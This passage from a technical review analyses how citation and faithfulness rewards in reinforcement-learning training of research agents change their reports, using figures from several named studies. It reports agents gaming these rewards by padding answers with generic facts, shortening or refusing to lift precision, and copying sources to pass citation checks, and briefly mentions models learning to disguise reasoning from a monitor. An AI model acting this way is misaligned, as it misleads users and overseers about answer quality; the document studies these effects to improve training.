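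In the last stage of training, the agent writes whole reports, and the reward drops these checks and covers only the four quality dimensions. The reports also contain more text to check by then, as the agent wrote about 21 passages per report after imitation training, 37 after the single-action stage and 40 at the end. The developers report quality scores for all three points (46.73, 48.81 and 50.11) but no citation scores, so it is unclear whether the earlier training on faithfulness lasted. The final stage had only 50 steps, so the agent had little time to unlearn it.

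The developers had already used the same quality score in the imitation stage. They had a larger model expand each report up to 12 times and kept the draft that scored highest. The score did not check sources, so a longer draft with weaker sources could be selected.

MindDR's writer has a citation term in its reward throughout reinforcement learning, but the term mostly rewards quantity. It compares the agent's report with a reference report by a stronger model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A citation is valid if its description is relevant enough to the cited passage. If the reference has 40 citations, the agent needs 70% as many, or 28.

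| Agent's report | Citation term |
|---|---|
| 28 citations, all valid | +0.1 |
| 100 citations, 28 valid | +0.1 |
| 28 citations, none valid | −0.1 |
| 27 citations, all valid | −1 |

A report gains 0.9 for reaching 28 citations, even if none is valid, and another 0.2 if enough of them are. A report with 27 valid citations therefore scores far below one with 28 invalid ones. The number of citations counts 4.5 times as much as their validity, whatever weight the team gives the whole term. Once the agent has 28 valid citations, it can add any number of invalid ones without lowering its score.

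Validity is also a weaker requirement than support, since a page about London's traffic could be relevant to a claim that the charge cut journey times and still contradict it. The term should prevent a writer from leaving out its sources, which is a sensible concern for a product, but it gives much less protection against misusing them.

The Li Auto team reserves the auxiliary reward terms for problems that simple rules can detect, such as missing citations and broken tables, because it thinks extra model judges would add noise and ambiguity. It leaves problems that need judgement, such as conclusions that conflict with the retrieved material, to a later stage, which trains the writer on its own better and worse reports.

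The concern about noise is reasonable, since GRPO can turn a single mistaken verdict into a large penalty. But moving the problem to a later stage only helps if the judges there check for it. The team lists comprehensiveness, logical consistency, language quality and tense accuracy as the dimensions for those judges. The list may be incomplete, but it doesn't include support from sources.

### Training with no weight on citations

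O-Researcher gives citations no weight at all, and its DeepResearch Bench scores show how they changed over training.

| Stage | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen-2.5-72B) | 33.38 | 44.27 | 8.96 |
| After imitation training | 46.24 | 29.13 | 22.63 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.48 | 31.99 | 26.01 |

Imitation training taught the agent to write much fuller reports but lowered its citation accuracy by 15 points. Reinforcement learning then recovered about three of those points, even though no reward term checked citations. The team credits a reward it designed for "factual grounding", but nothing in the formula measures grounding. More likely, the tool-use term taught the agent to open more pages, which gave it better material. AgenticRAG-R1's citations also improved without a citation term. The roughly three-point gain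 could also be partly chance.

If citation accuracy means effective citations divided by all citations, the original model gave roughly 20 citations per report, of which 11 failed. After imitation training it gave about 78, of which 55 failed, and after reinforcement learning about 81, of which 55 still failed. The citations added in the last stage were therefore nearly all good, but the number of bad ones barely changed. The final reports would contain about five times as many unsupported citations as the original model's.

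On another benchmark, DeepResearchGym, the final agent had a citation precision of 51.45, the highest in the comparison. *O-Researcher* gives no scores on that benchmark for the earlier stages, so we can't tell from this result what the training changed.

Agents trained mainly on short questions with known answers are a more extreme case. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, none of the existing open research models included citations in its reports. Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter agent, nearly matched OpenAI's agent on content in the scientific literature benchmark. It scored 89.5 on the rubric, against 91.5 for OpenAI's, and 96.4 on answer precision, against 95.6. But it scored zero for citations, which count for half of that benchmark, so its overall score was 46.5.

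Training that rewards only the right answer gives an agent no reason to learn to cite, but that doesn't prove the training removed an ability the model once had. Before further training, the 8-billion-parameter model that DR Tulu started from reached a citation precision of 53.7 and a recall of 40.3 when Shao and colleagues gave it their search tools and told it to cite its sources. Some of the open agents might also have cited their sources with better instructions.

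### A citation reward switched off and on

DR Tulu's developers changed the weight on citations partway through training. The agent's reward initially combined a rubric score, a citation reward, a search term and a format term. The search term was the number of searches divided by three, up to a maximum of 1. The format term gave 0.5 for marking the final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one valid search.

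The search and format terms probably stopped mattering early. The format term reached its maximum, and the agent averaged three or four tool calls per report, enough for most reports to earn the full search reward. So when Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650, little besides the rubric score distinguished one report's reward from another's.

They dropped it because it had converged and its many calls to the judge slowed training. Each step produced 256 reports. If each report has 30 cited claims and the judge gives the two marks for each claim in separate calls, one step takes about 15,000 calls.

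A reward that has converged can still penalise a report that gains a little on the rubric by citing carelessly. Without the reward, that report would score higher than a carefully cited one. Citation performance did drop, and the agent trained without the reward for about 2,700 steps, or two thirds of the run, before the team switched it back on at step 3,350. The paper doesn't give the size of the drop or say when it began. The final model's citation precision of 90.5 suggests that the agent recovered, but this was after 650 steps with the reward back on.

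To test whether the citation reward mattered, Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the agent from step 650 to step 1,300, keeping the reward for only one of them.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Scientific literature | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench, quality only | 42.1 | 41.4 |
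| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

They conclude that the rubrics, rather than the citation reward, were responsible for most of DR Tulu's improvement. The averages support this conclusion, but they are a poor way to detect a change in citations. Only the scientific literature benchmark scores citations, as two of its four equally weighted parts, so they make up an eighth of the overall average. An eight-point fall in both citation precision and recall would have lowered that average by only one point.

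The scientific literature score is a better indication. It was 0.3 points higher without the citation reward, so any large fall in citations would have needed an equally large rise in the two content scores to offset it. Those scores reached 92.4 and 98.8 in the final model, so they had limited room to rise that much. Citations therefore probably held up reasonably well for the first 650 steps without the reward. The main run went without it for four times as long, and the test doesn't cover the remaining steps.

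The citation reward may also have lowered the model's HealthBench score, since the copy trained without it scored two points higher. Shao and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 answered the same HealthBench questions twice, its score on a question changed by 17 points on average. Over 1,000 questions, most of that variation would cancel out, and the benchmark average would typically move by about half a point, so random variation in the answers alone probably doesn't explain a two-point gap. But two training runs from the same starting point can also produce different models by chance, and there was only one run of each kind. On DeepResearch Bench, the copy trained with the citation reward scored slightly higher.

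The team dropped the reward partly because of the cost of judging, so a cheaper judge might have allowed them to keep it. In a separate test, they replaced the GPT judges with the small open model that DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the agent scored 85.3 on scientific literature, against 85.8 with the GPT judges. The citation reward was again active only for the first 650 steps, so this was only a partial test, but a small local judge looks good enough to try. A developer could also check citations in only one group of reports in five, which would cut the number of calls for citation checks by 80% and still reward accurate citations some of the time.

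Shao and colleagues also set a minimum citation score outside the reward, when selecting reports for further training. They generated new reports with the agent after its imitation training, kept those that scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision, and trained the agent to imitate them. The agent improved slightly at first, but after reinforcement learning it did worse on HealthBench and on scientific literature than the version trained without this step, so they left the step out of the final run.

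The team didn't have the computing budget to test every combination of the extra reward terms. The main run used about 27,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 650 steps would take about 4,400. Testing five weights for the citation reward at that length would take 22,000 GPU-hours, not much less than the main run. Runs that short could also end before showing a slow decline in citation quality like the one that led the team to switch the reward back on.

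## What happened when faithfulness counted for more

Few developers can afford to train a research agent several times with different citation weights, so most of the controlled evidence comes from smaller models that answer from memory or from a single document. Rewarding these models more for accuracy nearly always made them more accurate, but some wrote shorter answers, some refused to answer, and some wrote longer answers that drifted away from the question. A model that reads sources can also copy them word for word.

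Each of these changes can raise the faithfulness score, so a developer needs other numbers to tell which one is happening.

| What the answers do | What else moves in the training logs |
|---|---|
| Get shorter | Supported claims fall along with unsupported ones |
| Hedge or refuse | More answers contain no checkable claims, while accuracy on the rest stays flat |
| Add padding | Supported claims rise while the win rate falls |
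| Copy the sources | Reports share longer runs of words with the retrieved text |

### Padding

Chen and colleagues ran the most useful of these experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that answered without searching, under five versions of their reward. All five include factual precision. Some add the logarithmic bonus for detail, and some add a relevance term that rewards answers a judge prefers to a reference answer. Training used about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

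| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (0.01), relevance (0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| Precision, detail (0.1), relevance (0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

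In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half and raised supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. This differs from the outcome they warn about, in which a model gives shorter answers because deleting doubtful claims raises precision. Despite the factual improvement over the original model, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time.

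Adding a small bonus for detail again raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The reply about Leon Wildes is an extreme example.

General facts are easier to support than specific ones, so padding a report with them raises its precision as well as its detail. If the congestion draft, with 16 supported claims out of 20, gains five supported claims about the history of road pricing, its faithfulness rises from 80% to 84%. It still contains the same four unsupported claims, and the user has more to read.

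The precision term probably provided most of the incentive to pad. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision that came with it adds 0.048. A model trained on precision alone would therefore have received a higher reward if it had padded as heavily as the model with the detail bonus did. Perhaps the bonus pushed the model towards padding, which precision already rewarded. The two runs may also differ partly by chance, since the results come without margins of error.

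The relevance term fixed the problem, raising the win rate to 54.4%, but precision fell by 1.6 points and the model made one fewer supported claim. The trained model still made 23% more supported claims than the original. Chen and colleagues present this version as their main model.

By rough arithmetic, though, padding would still have raised the reward even with the relevance term. Under the reward that produced the main model, the padded model with the 36.9% win rate would get about 0.745 + 0.1 × 0.369 = 0.78, and the main model 0.681 + 0.1 × 0.544 = 0.74. The true training rewards would differ somewhat, because these are benchmark figures and the judge in training was a weaker model than GPT-4o. But the gap suggests that the relevance term worked by steering the model early on. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and a win makes a clear difference of 0.1 over a loss, even when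 the answers are about equally precise. Chen and colleagues made only one pass through the questions. With longer training, the model might learn to pad again, so a developer should keep watching the win rate after it has recovered.

Padding returned when Chen and colleagues raised the detail weight to 0.1. The model then made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its win rate was 45.7%. Compared with the main model, the extra claims added about 0.041 to the reward, while lower precision subtracted 0.011 and the lower win rate subtracted 0.009. They consider either the main model or the version with the small detail bonus reasonable, depending on how much related information a user wants.

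A fall in win rate is a good warning, but a high win rate is little evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time, although their precision was 38.3, against 51.4 for Qwen2.5's. Training on win rate alone might therefore produce a less accurate model.

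No people checked these results. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human fact-checking and call the cost prohibitive. That is true of a full evaluation, but checking 200 answers would cost about $800 and would help establish whether human readers penalize the padding as much as GPT-4o does.

### Shorter answers

The same project did produce shorter answers before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and then trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

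Picking the best of ten probably favours short answers. If each claim has an even chance of being right, the precision of a five-claim answer has a standard deviation of 0.22, and that of a 40-claim answer only 0.08. The highest-scoring answer in a batch will therefore often be a short one that scored well by chance. The win rate stayed at 51.0%, so the judge didn't penalise the loss of detail, and a developer who looked only at precision and win rate would have missed it.

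Chen and colleagues also tried preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They expected the more accurate answer in each pair to be shorter, and they didn't want the model to learn to prefer short answers. So they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 points. Supported claims rose from 17.5 to 25.7, and precision rose to 67.8. But the win rate fell from 51.0% to 37.8%, because the rule controlled the answers' length but not their relevance. Reinforcement learning with the relevance term reached almost the same precision, 68.1, with a win rate nearly 17 points higher.

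The clearest case of shortening comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of short questions, open questions without sources, and questions about a supplied long document. For long answers, the main reward was 1 if a judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. They also subtracted up to 0.2 each for too little information and faulty formatting.

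Multiplying the number of claims per answer by the share that were accurate gives the number of accurate claims before and after training.

| Benchmark and model | All claims | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document, MiMo | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Supplied document, Qwen | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Biographies, MiMo | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
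| Biographies, Qwen | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact, MiMo | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| LongFact, Qwen | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

The questions with a supplied document are the closest to a research agent's writing step, since the judge checks the answer against a text the model has read. On these questions, MiMo lost about four accurate claims for each inaccurate one it removed. Shortening worked much better on biographies, where both models were already wrong most of the time. Qwen removed ten inaccurate claims per answer and ended with a slightly larger number of accurate ones. The loss of accurate claims from shortening seems to depend heavily on how often the model was right before, so a capable research agent might lose more than these small models did on biographies.

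A plausible reason is the way the reward is calculated. A bare answer that is certain to pass scores 0.8, because it loses the full 0.2 for lack of information. A rich answer scores 1.0 if every claim passes and 0 if one fails. Adding detail therefore raises the expected reward only if the extra claims have more than an 80% chance of all passing. Five extra claims with a 95% chance each have a combined chance of 77%, so the model scores higher on average by leaving them out.

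Chen, Asai and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, and their 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its correct claims. Two differences might explain the contrast. Their checker penalised only contradictions, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge required support for every claim. Wang and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which Chen, Asai and colleagues had found important for preventing very short answers. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of supported claims, individual claims became marginally more accurate and the accuracy of whole answers hardly changed.

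Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore the missing detail:

- **A win rate.** A judge compared each answer with one from the original model, and the reward was 1 if it preferred the new answer for being more informative. The judge's instructions were to ignore accuracy. The number of claims did not rise meaningfully. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors.
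- **A claim count.** The reward grew with the number of claims, as a share of the number in the original model's answer. Answers did get longer, mostly late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions on all three benchmarks.

The failure of the win rate fits Chen and colleagues' results, in which adding a relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points over precision alone but barely changed the number of supported claims. A win-rate term seems to affect what the claims are about much more than how many there are, so it works well against padding but poorly against short answers. If Wang and colleagues are right about why the judge preferred the short answers, those answers may not have been worse for the reader.

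The claim count failed because it rewarded every claim, accurate or not. Chen and colleagues' detail bonus counts only supported claims, and raising its weight tenfold barely changed precision, which went from 67.1 to 67.0.

### Raising the weight in steps

Most of these experiments switch a reward term on or off. Li and colleagues varied the weights more gradually with KLCF, their checklist method for models that answer without searching. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three factual terms whose weights add up to 1. The recall and precision terms compare an answer with a checklist of facts that the original model can state correctly. The truth term also covers the rest of the answer. It averages a second model's estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. Small terms for readability, length and format stayed on throughout.

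The table is ordered by the weight on truth. The recall figures are the recall part of F1@K, where K is 64 for LongFact and 32 for LongWiki. The win rates compare each trained model with the original on LongFact and on Factory, a set of harder questions.

| Truth weight | Recall weight | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
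| Original model | – | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.661 | – | – |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.695 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.692 | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.434 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that moving weight from the checklist to truth steadily improves precision and consistently lowers recall. Their figures only partly support this. As the truth weight rises from 0 to 0.5, LongFact precision and recall both improve, and LongWiki recall barely changes. Recall drops sharply only when the recall weight goes to zero. This suggests that a fairly strict truth term does little harm to coverage as long as another term rewards coverage. But no run combines a high truth weight with a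 small recall weight, such as 0.1, so we don't know how small a recall weight would be enough.

Lost detail only partly explains the results of the runs without a recall term. On LongWiki, training on truth alone did reduce detail, with recall falling from 0.661 in the original model to 0.369. On LongFact, recall was slightly higher than the original model's (0.633 against 0.614), yet the win rate was only 36.8%. On Factory, training on truth alone raised precision from about 0.31 to 0.49 and left recall unchanged, yet the judge preferred the original model's answers about 85% of the time. The judge was told to rank answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and the trained model did at least as well on both as measured by precision and recall. Padding is one possible explanation, because this kind of recall gives credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, but Li and colleagues did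 not test for it.

The Factory win rate fell steadily from 81.5% to 65.5% as the truth weight rose to 0.5, which is a reason for some caution even about moderate weights. Precision and recall on the same questions both improved, so a developer looking only at claim counts would have missed the decline.

With a recall term, a stricter reward made answers much longer. In the run with a truth weight of 0.5, which Li and colleagues consider the best, responses, including their reasoning, grew from about 100 tokens to about 700. The length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048, so it hardly applied. A developer can tell from the logs that this run was healthy, because recall rose from about 0.4 to 0.75, checklist precision from 0.88 to 0.98 and truth from 0.85 to 0.95, while the readability score also climbed. If truth had risen while recall stayed flat or fell, it would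 have been a sign that the agent was learning to say less.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on precision alone and then added a term for the number of claims. These runs started from a version of the 14-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate a stronger model. The extra term raised LongFact recall from 0.406 to 0.652 and the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%, while precision fell slightly, from 0.780 to 0.757. Chen and colleagues, however, saw their win rate fall when they added a detail bonus to precision. The judges may explain the difference, because a judge that rewards comprehensiveness will tend to favor answers with more claims. A developer should check what the judge's instructions ask for before relying on a win rate as a guardrail.

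The most severe shortening came from a baseline in the same set of comparisons that relied on the model's own estimates of whether its claims were true. LongFact recall fell from 0.614 to 0.232, while precision rose only from 0.685 to 0.718, and the win rate was under 9%. A model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones loses a lot of content for a small gain in accuracy.

### Refusals and missing answers

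When Wang and colleagues read their trained models' biography answers, they found that Qwen had begun refusing about 30% of the questions and MiMo about 20%. Qwen's share of biographies with no errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but an answer with no claims counts as correct, so perhaps 30 of those 44 percentage points come from refusals.

The reward may have encouraged this. Under the judge's instructions, opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers need no support, and an answer passes if every other sentence has it. A polite refusal would therefore pass and score at least 0.8, because it could lose at most 0.2 for lack of information. An answer made of cautious generalities could pass the same way. None of these experiments measures hedging directly, but a developer could watch for it by tracking the number of words per checkable claim, which would rise if a model replaced facts with qualifications.

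Refusing is also quick to learn. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its rate of correct answers barely rose. A developer who stopped at step 40 would have a model that had learned little except to decline. Accuracy started to climb only after the error rate had levelled off, and by the end of training it had risen from 36.5% to 45.9%.

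Training longer doesn't always bring the second phase. On SimpleQA, a harder set of questions, Qwen's error rate fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Qwen had learned to decline questions it couldn't answer, which is useful, but it had learned no new answers. An error rate that falls without a matching rise in correct answers is the warning sign in the logs. Whether that is a failure depends on how many of the declined questions the model could have answered.

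A developer has some control over this through the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it had no answer. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The result also suggests that the model had learned to refuse when instructed, but not to recognise its own ignorance in general.

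Agents can also stop answering questions when the reward has no penalty for errors. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer short questions by searching Wikipedia. These agents wrote answers of a few words rather than reports. One reward, exact match, gave credit only for an answer identical to the known one. The other, F1, gave partial credit for overlapping words. Training with F1 led to a collapse in which the overall score dropped sharply along with the share of questions answered, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly stable.

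Xu and colleagues attribute this to the F1 reward giving zero for missing answers as well as wrong ones, so the agent gains nothing by trying and drifts into not answering. That explanation seems incomplete, because exact match also gives zero for both and its training was more stable. In theory, a guess can never earn less than no answer under either reward, so the collapse looks more like an accident of training than a strategy that the reward favours. The result also runs against the idea that a stricter reward makes agents stop answering. Exact match, the stricter reward, gave slightly shorter and more accurate answers, with the 7-billion-parameter model averaging 42.2% accuracy, against 39.1% under F1.

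To fix this, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. Training became stable, and average accuracy rose to 42.9% for the larger model and from 28.8% to 32.1% for the smaller one. The larger model's gain over exact match is less than one percentage point, which may not mean much.

Penalizing silence has a drawback for research reports. If silence earns −0.1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the agent always scores higher by guessing. Guessing does limited harm when the developer has a known answer to check against. In a long report, a penalty for leaving out part of the question would encourage the agent to invent a finding, unless another term in the reward checked the finding against its source. A developer could reserve the penalty for reports that neither answer the question nor explain what the search failed to find.

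Wang and colleagues also tried checking the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Checking every step raised scores on the supplied documents but lowered them on LongFact, and it took a lot of computing. They suggest that the judge mistook tentative steps, which the model later corrected, for false claims. The same could happen if a developer scored a research agent's working notes for faithfulness, since the notes will contain guesses that the agent goes on to test. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in research agents, also warns that models can learn to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

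### Copying

We can't learn much about copying from the experiments on models that answer from memory, because those models have no source to copy. Copying is a safe way for a research agent to pass a citation check, so a report that copies can score well for faithfulness without explaining anything or relating one source to another.

Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of what DR Tulu's changing rubrics can suppress. The language model that proposes new rubric items receives the search results along with the reports, so it can detect copied passages. It is told to propose faults that are clear, active mistakes rather than missing strengths. If three of the eight reports contain long copied passages and the other five don't, the model can add copying as a fault. The three reports then lose points, and GRPO makes similar reports less likely.

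The method can miss copying. If all eight reports copy, an item about copying gives them all the same score, and the system discards it. The rubric judge also has no retrieved text to compare with the report, so it can only judge by style whether a passage is a copy. In the run where the small open model replaced the GPT judges, the model that proposed new items also received only the final reports, so no part of the rubric scoring could compare the reports with their sources.

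Shao and colleagues give no figures for copying before or after the rubrics changed. They instead measured stray Python code in a demonstration with a single question. A negative item about irrelevant code appeared in the rubric during training, and fewer responses contained code than under a fixed rubric. In a longer comparison on three benchmarks, removing the changing rubrics lowered scores by up to two points on average, and the gap widened as training went on. Both results suggest that the method can pick up faults that nobody anticipated, but neither establishes that it reduces copying.

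A program could detect copying more reliably than a judge. It would find the longest run of words that the report shares with each snippet it cites and subtract points for long runs outside quotation marks. This takes almost no compute, works even when every report copies, and doesn't depend on a judge's view of the style. An agent could still evade the check by changing every tenth word, so the rubric item would remain useful for catching close paraphrase.

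### Agents that write full reports

Very few controlled experiments of this kind seem to exist for agents that write full reports. O-Researcher, AgentCPM-Report, MindDR and DR Tulu all have published rewards, but only DR Tulu describes training with and without a citation term. The two versions had similar overall scores, as the previous section described, but those scores don't show whether the reports became shorter, vaguer or more heavily copied.

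The other evidence from search agents concerns different reward terms. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose reward added a small score for correct formatting to one for correct answers. The format score climbed steadily while the score for correct answers fluctuated without a clear trend. When the developers counted the format score only for correct answers, both improved together. A faithfulness term could crowd out coverage in the same way, with the faithfulness score rising steadily from the start while the coverage score fluctuated.

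A single run with a heavier citation weight would show which of the changes to reports had taken place, if the developer tracked a few measurements. DR Tulu's citation reward already splits each report into claims and marks the support for each, so the counts of supported, partly supported and uncited claims are available at every step while the reward is on. The developer would need to add a win rate on a small sample of reports, from a judge instructed to consider relevance, and a program that measures overlap with the sources.

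## Is the loss a tuning cost or a capability cost?

When a developer gives citations more weight in the reward and coverage falls, they can tell from the training logs how the reports changed, but not whether the loss was avoidable. The loss is a tuning cost if a better reward, weight or training run would remove it with the same model, sources and search budget. Otherwise, it is a capability cost.

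A tuning cost is much easier to prove than a capability cost, because one run that reaches the higher faithfulness and keeps its coverage is enough. Failed runs can't prove a capability cost, since another reward might work. The best a developer can do is try many rewards, find that they all fail at about the same point, and then identify what the agent was missing.

### The test, step by step

1. Fix the model, the sources and the search budget. Every run should start from the same model, train for the same number of steps and search the same frozen collection of documents, since the live web changes between runs. The search budget includes how much of each page the agent reads, as well as how many tool calls it can make.
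2. Sweep the weights and the combination rules. A weighted sum can skip part of the trade-off curve, so the sweep should also include a product and a floor under faithfulness. It should include very small weights too, because Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Correctness* that faithfulness weights above 0.05 made a search agent's answers less accurate.
3. Plot coverage against faithfulness for every run, on questions that the agent didn't see in training. The trade-off curve is the upper edge of the points.
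4. Compare reports of equal length, since length affects both scores. The developer can set a common word limit or compare only reports of similar length.
5. Score the reports with judges that played no part in training, and have people check a sample.
6. Repeat the best runs with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.
7. Raise the search budget, for example from ten tool calls to 20, then train again and see whether the curve moves.

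Suppose an agent scores 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.60 for coverage, and raising the faithfulness weight changes these scores to 0.95 and 0.45. If the best run in a sweep of training settings scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.56 for coverage, then 0.11 of the 0.15 loss in coverage was a tuning cost. The other 0.04 is an upper limit on the capability cost, because an untried setting might do better.

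| Result of the test | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Some run reaches the higher faithfulness with no loss of coverage | The whole loss was a tuning cost |
| Some run recovers part of the loss | That part was a tuning cost, and the rest is undecided |
| Every rule and seed loses about the same coverage, and more searching restores it | A capability cost that the search budget sets |
| More searching doesn't help, but a stronger model or better sources do | A capability cost that the model or the sources set |
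| The loss disappears when people check the claims instead of the judge | A tuning cost that the judge's mistakes cause |

The full test needs 45 runs to cover five weights, three combination rules and three seeds. If each run takes about 4,400 GPU-hours, roughly the compute for 650 steps of DR Tulu's training, the sweep takes 198,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times as much as the agent's main run. A developer could try each of the 15 settings once and then repeat only the best three with the other two seeds, which cuts the total to 21 runs. The final comparison should then use only the repeats, because the best of 15 single runs probably scored well partly by chance.

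The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of reward. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more accurate. When a second judge regraded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, up to a third of the grades changed. Two runs of their claim checker on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A gap of a point or two between two training runs is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off.

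### Evidence that the agent never found

An agent can't cite a study that its searches never returned. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how much this reduces a small research agent's coverage. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it tests the effect of sources and reading, not of rewards.

The agent was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. It wrote reports on 63 questions, each drawn from the title and abstract of a 2025 research paper. The correct sources for each question were the papers that the research paper cited, 17.7 on average. All of them were in a frozen collection of 1,062 documents, so the agent could miss a source only by failing to retrieve it or by leaving it out of the report.

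In half of the runs, the agent used whatever its search returned, and in the other half Chaganti gave it the right papers. Chaganti also varied how many characters of each source the model saw. Faithfulness here counts only cited claims, and recall is the share of the right papers that the agent cited. Chaganti multiplies faithfulness by recall to get a score called trustworthy coverage.

| Sources | Characters seen per source | Faithfulness | Recall | Trustworthy coverage |
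|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Right papers supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Right papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

When the agent saw more of each source, its faithfulness rose to about 0.58, whether or not the sources were the right ones. It also made slightly more cited claims, so the gain didn't come from saying less. The change added only about 235 tokens to the average report.

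Recall on retrieved sources stayed near 0.40 no matter how much the agent read. The search returned 43% of the right papers, and the agent cited more than 90% of those, so a reward that changed only the writing could not raise recall above 0.43. This is the clearest example here of a capability cost, though a reward that taught the agent to write better queries might reduce it.

Training for faithfulness might raise trustworthy coverage, although Chaganti concludes that only better retrieval can do so once the agent sees enough of each source. By the study's own figures, if training raised faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.90 at the same recall, trustworthy coverage would be about 0.36, more than the agent achieved when it had all the right papers. Retrieval isn't the only limit on recall either, since the agent cited only about 60% of those papers.

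In a separate test on shorter reports, a further step removed unsupported claims from the agent's draft. This raised faithfulness from 0.437 to 0.689 but cut recall from 0.385 to 0.267, so the reports lost almost a third of their correct sources. Rewriting weak claims or changing their citations had similar effects, and all three repairs raised trustworthy coverage from 0.17 in the draft to between 0.18 and 0.20.

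These figures come from one small model, one collection of papers and one seed. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for randomness in the model's writing. A paper's first characters are its title and abstract, so the gain may come partly from reading past the abstract rather than from reading more. The faithfulness score ignores sentences without citations, which made up over half of the total. A second judge also found that faithfulness rose as the model read more, from 0.44 to 0.61 on retrieved sources, but it found a gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of source, where the main judge found almost none.

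The software around the model also affects coverage. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.67 points higher on overall coverage with LangChain's Open Deep Research than with the benchmark's own framework. The comparison covers only 24 cases, and the frameworks probably differ in more than their search budgets, but the lower score was not the model's limit.

### Conclusions that no single source states

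Some of the most useful sentences in a report combine several sources. If one page reports that London's charge cut traffic by 18% and another reports that Stockholm's cut it by 20%, together they support the sentence "Stockholm's charge cut traffic slightly more than London's", though neither page states it.

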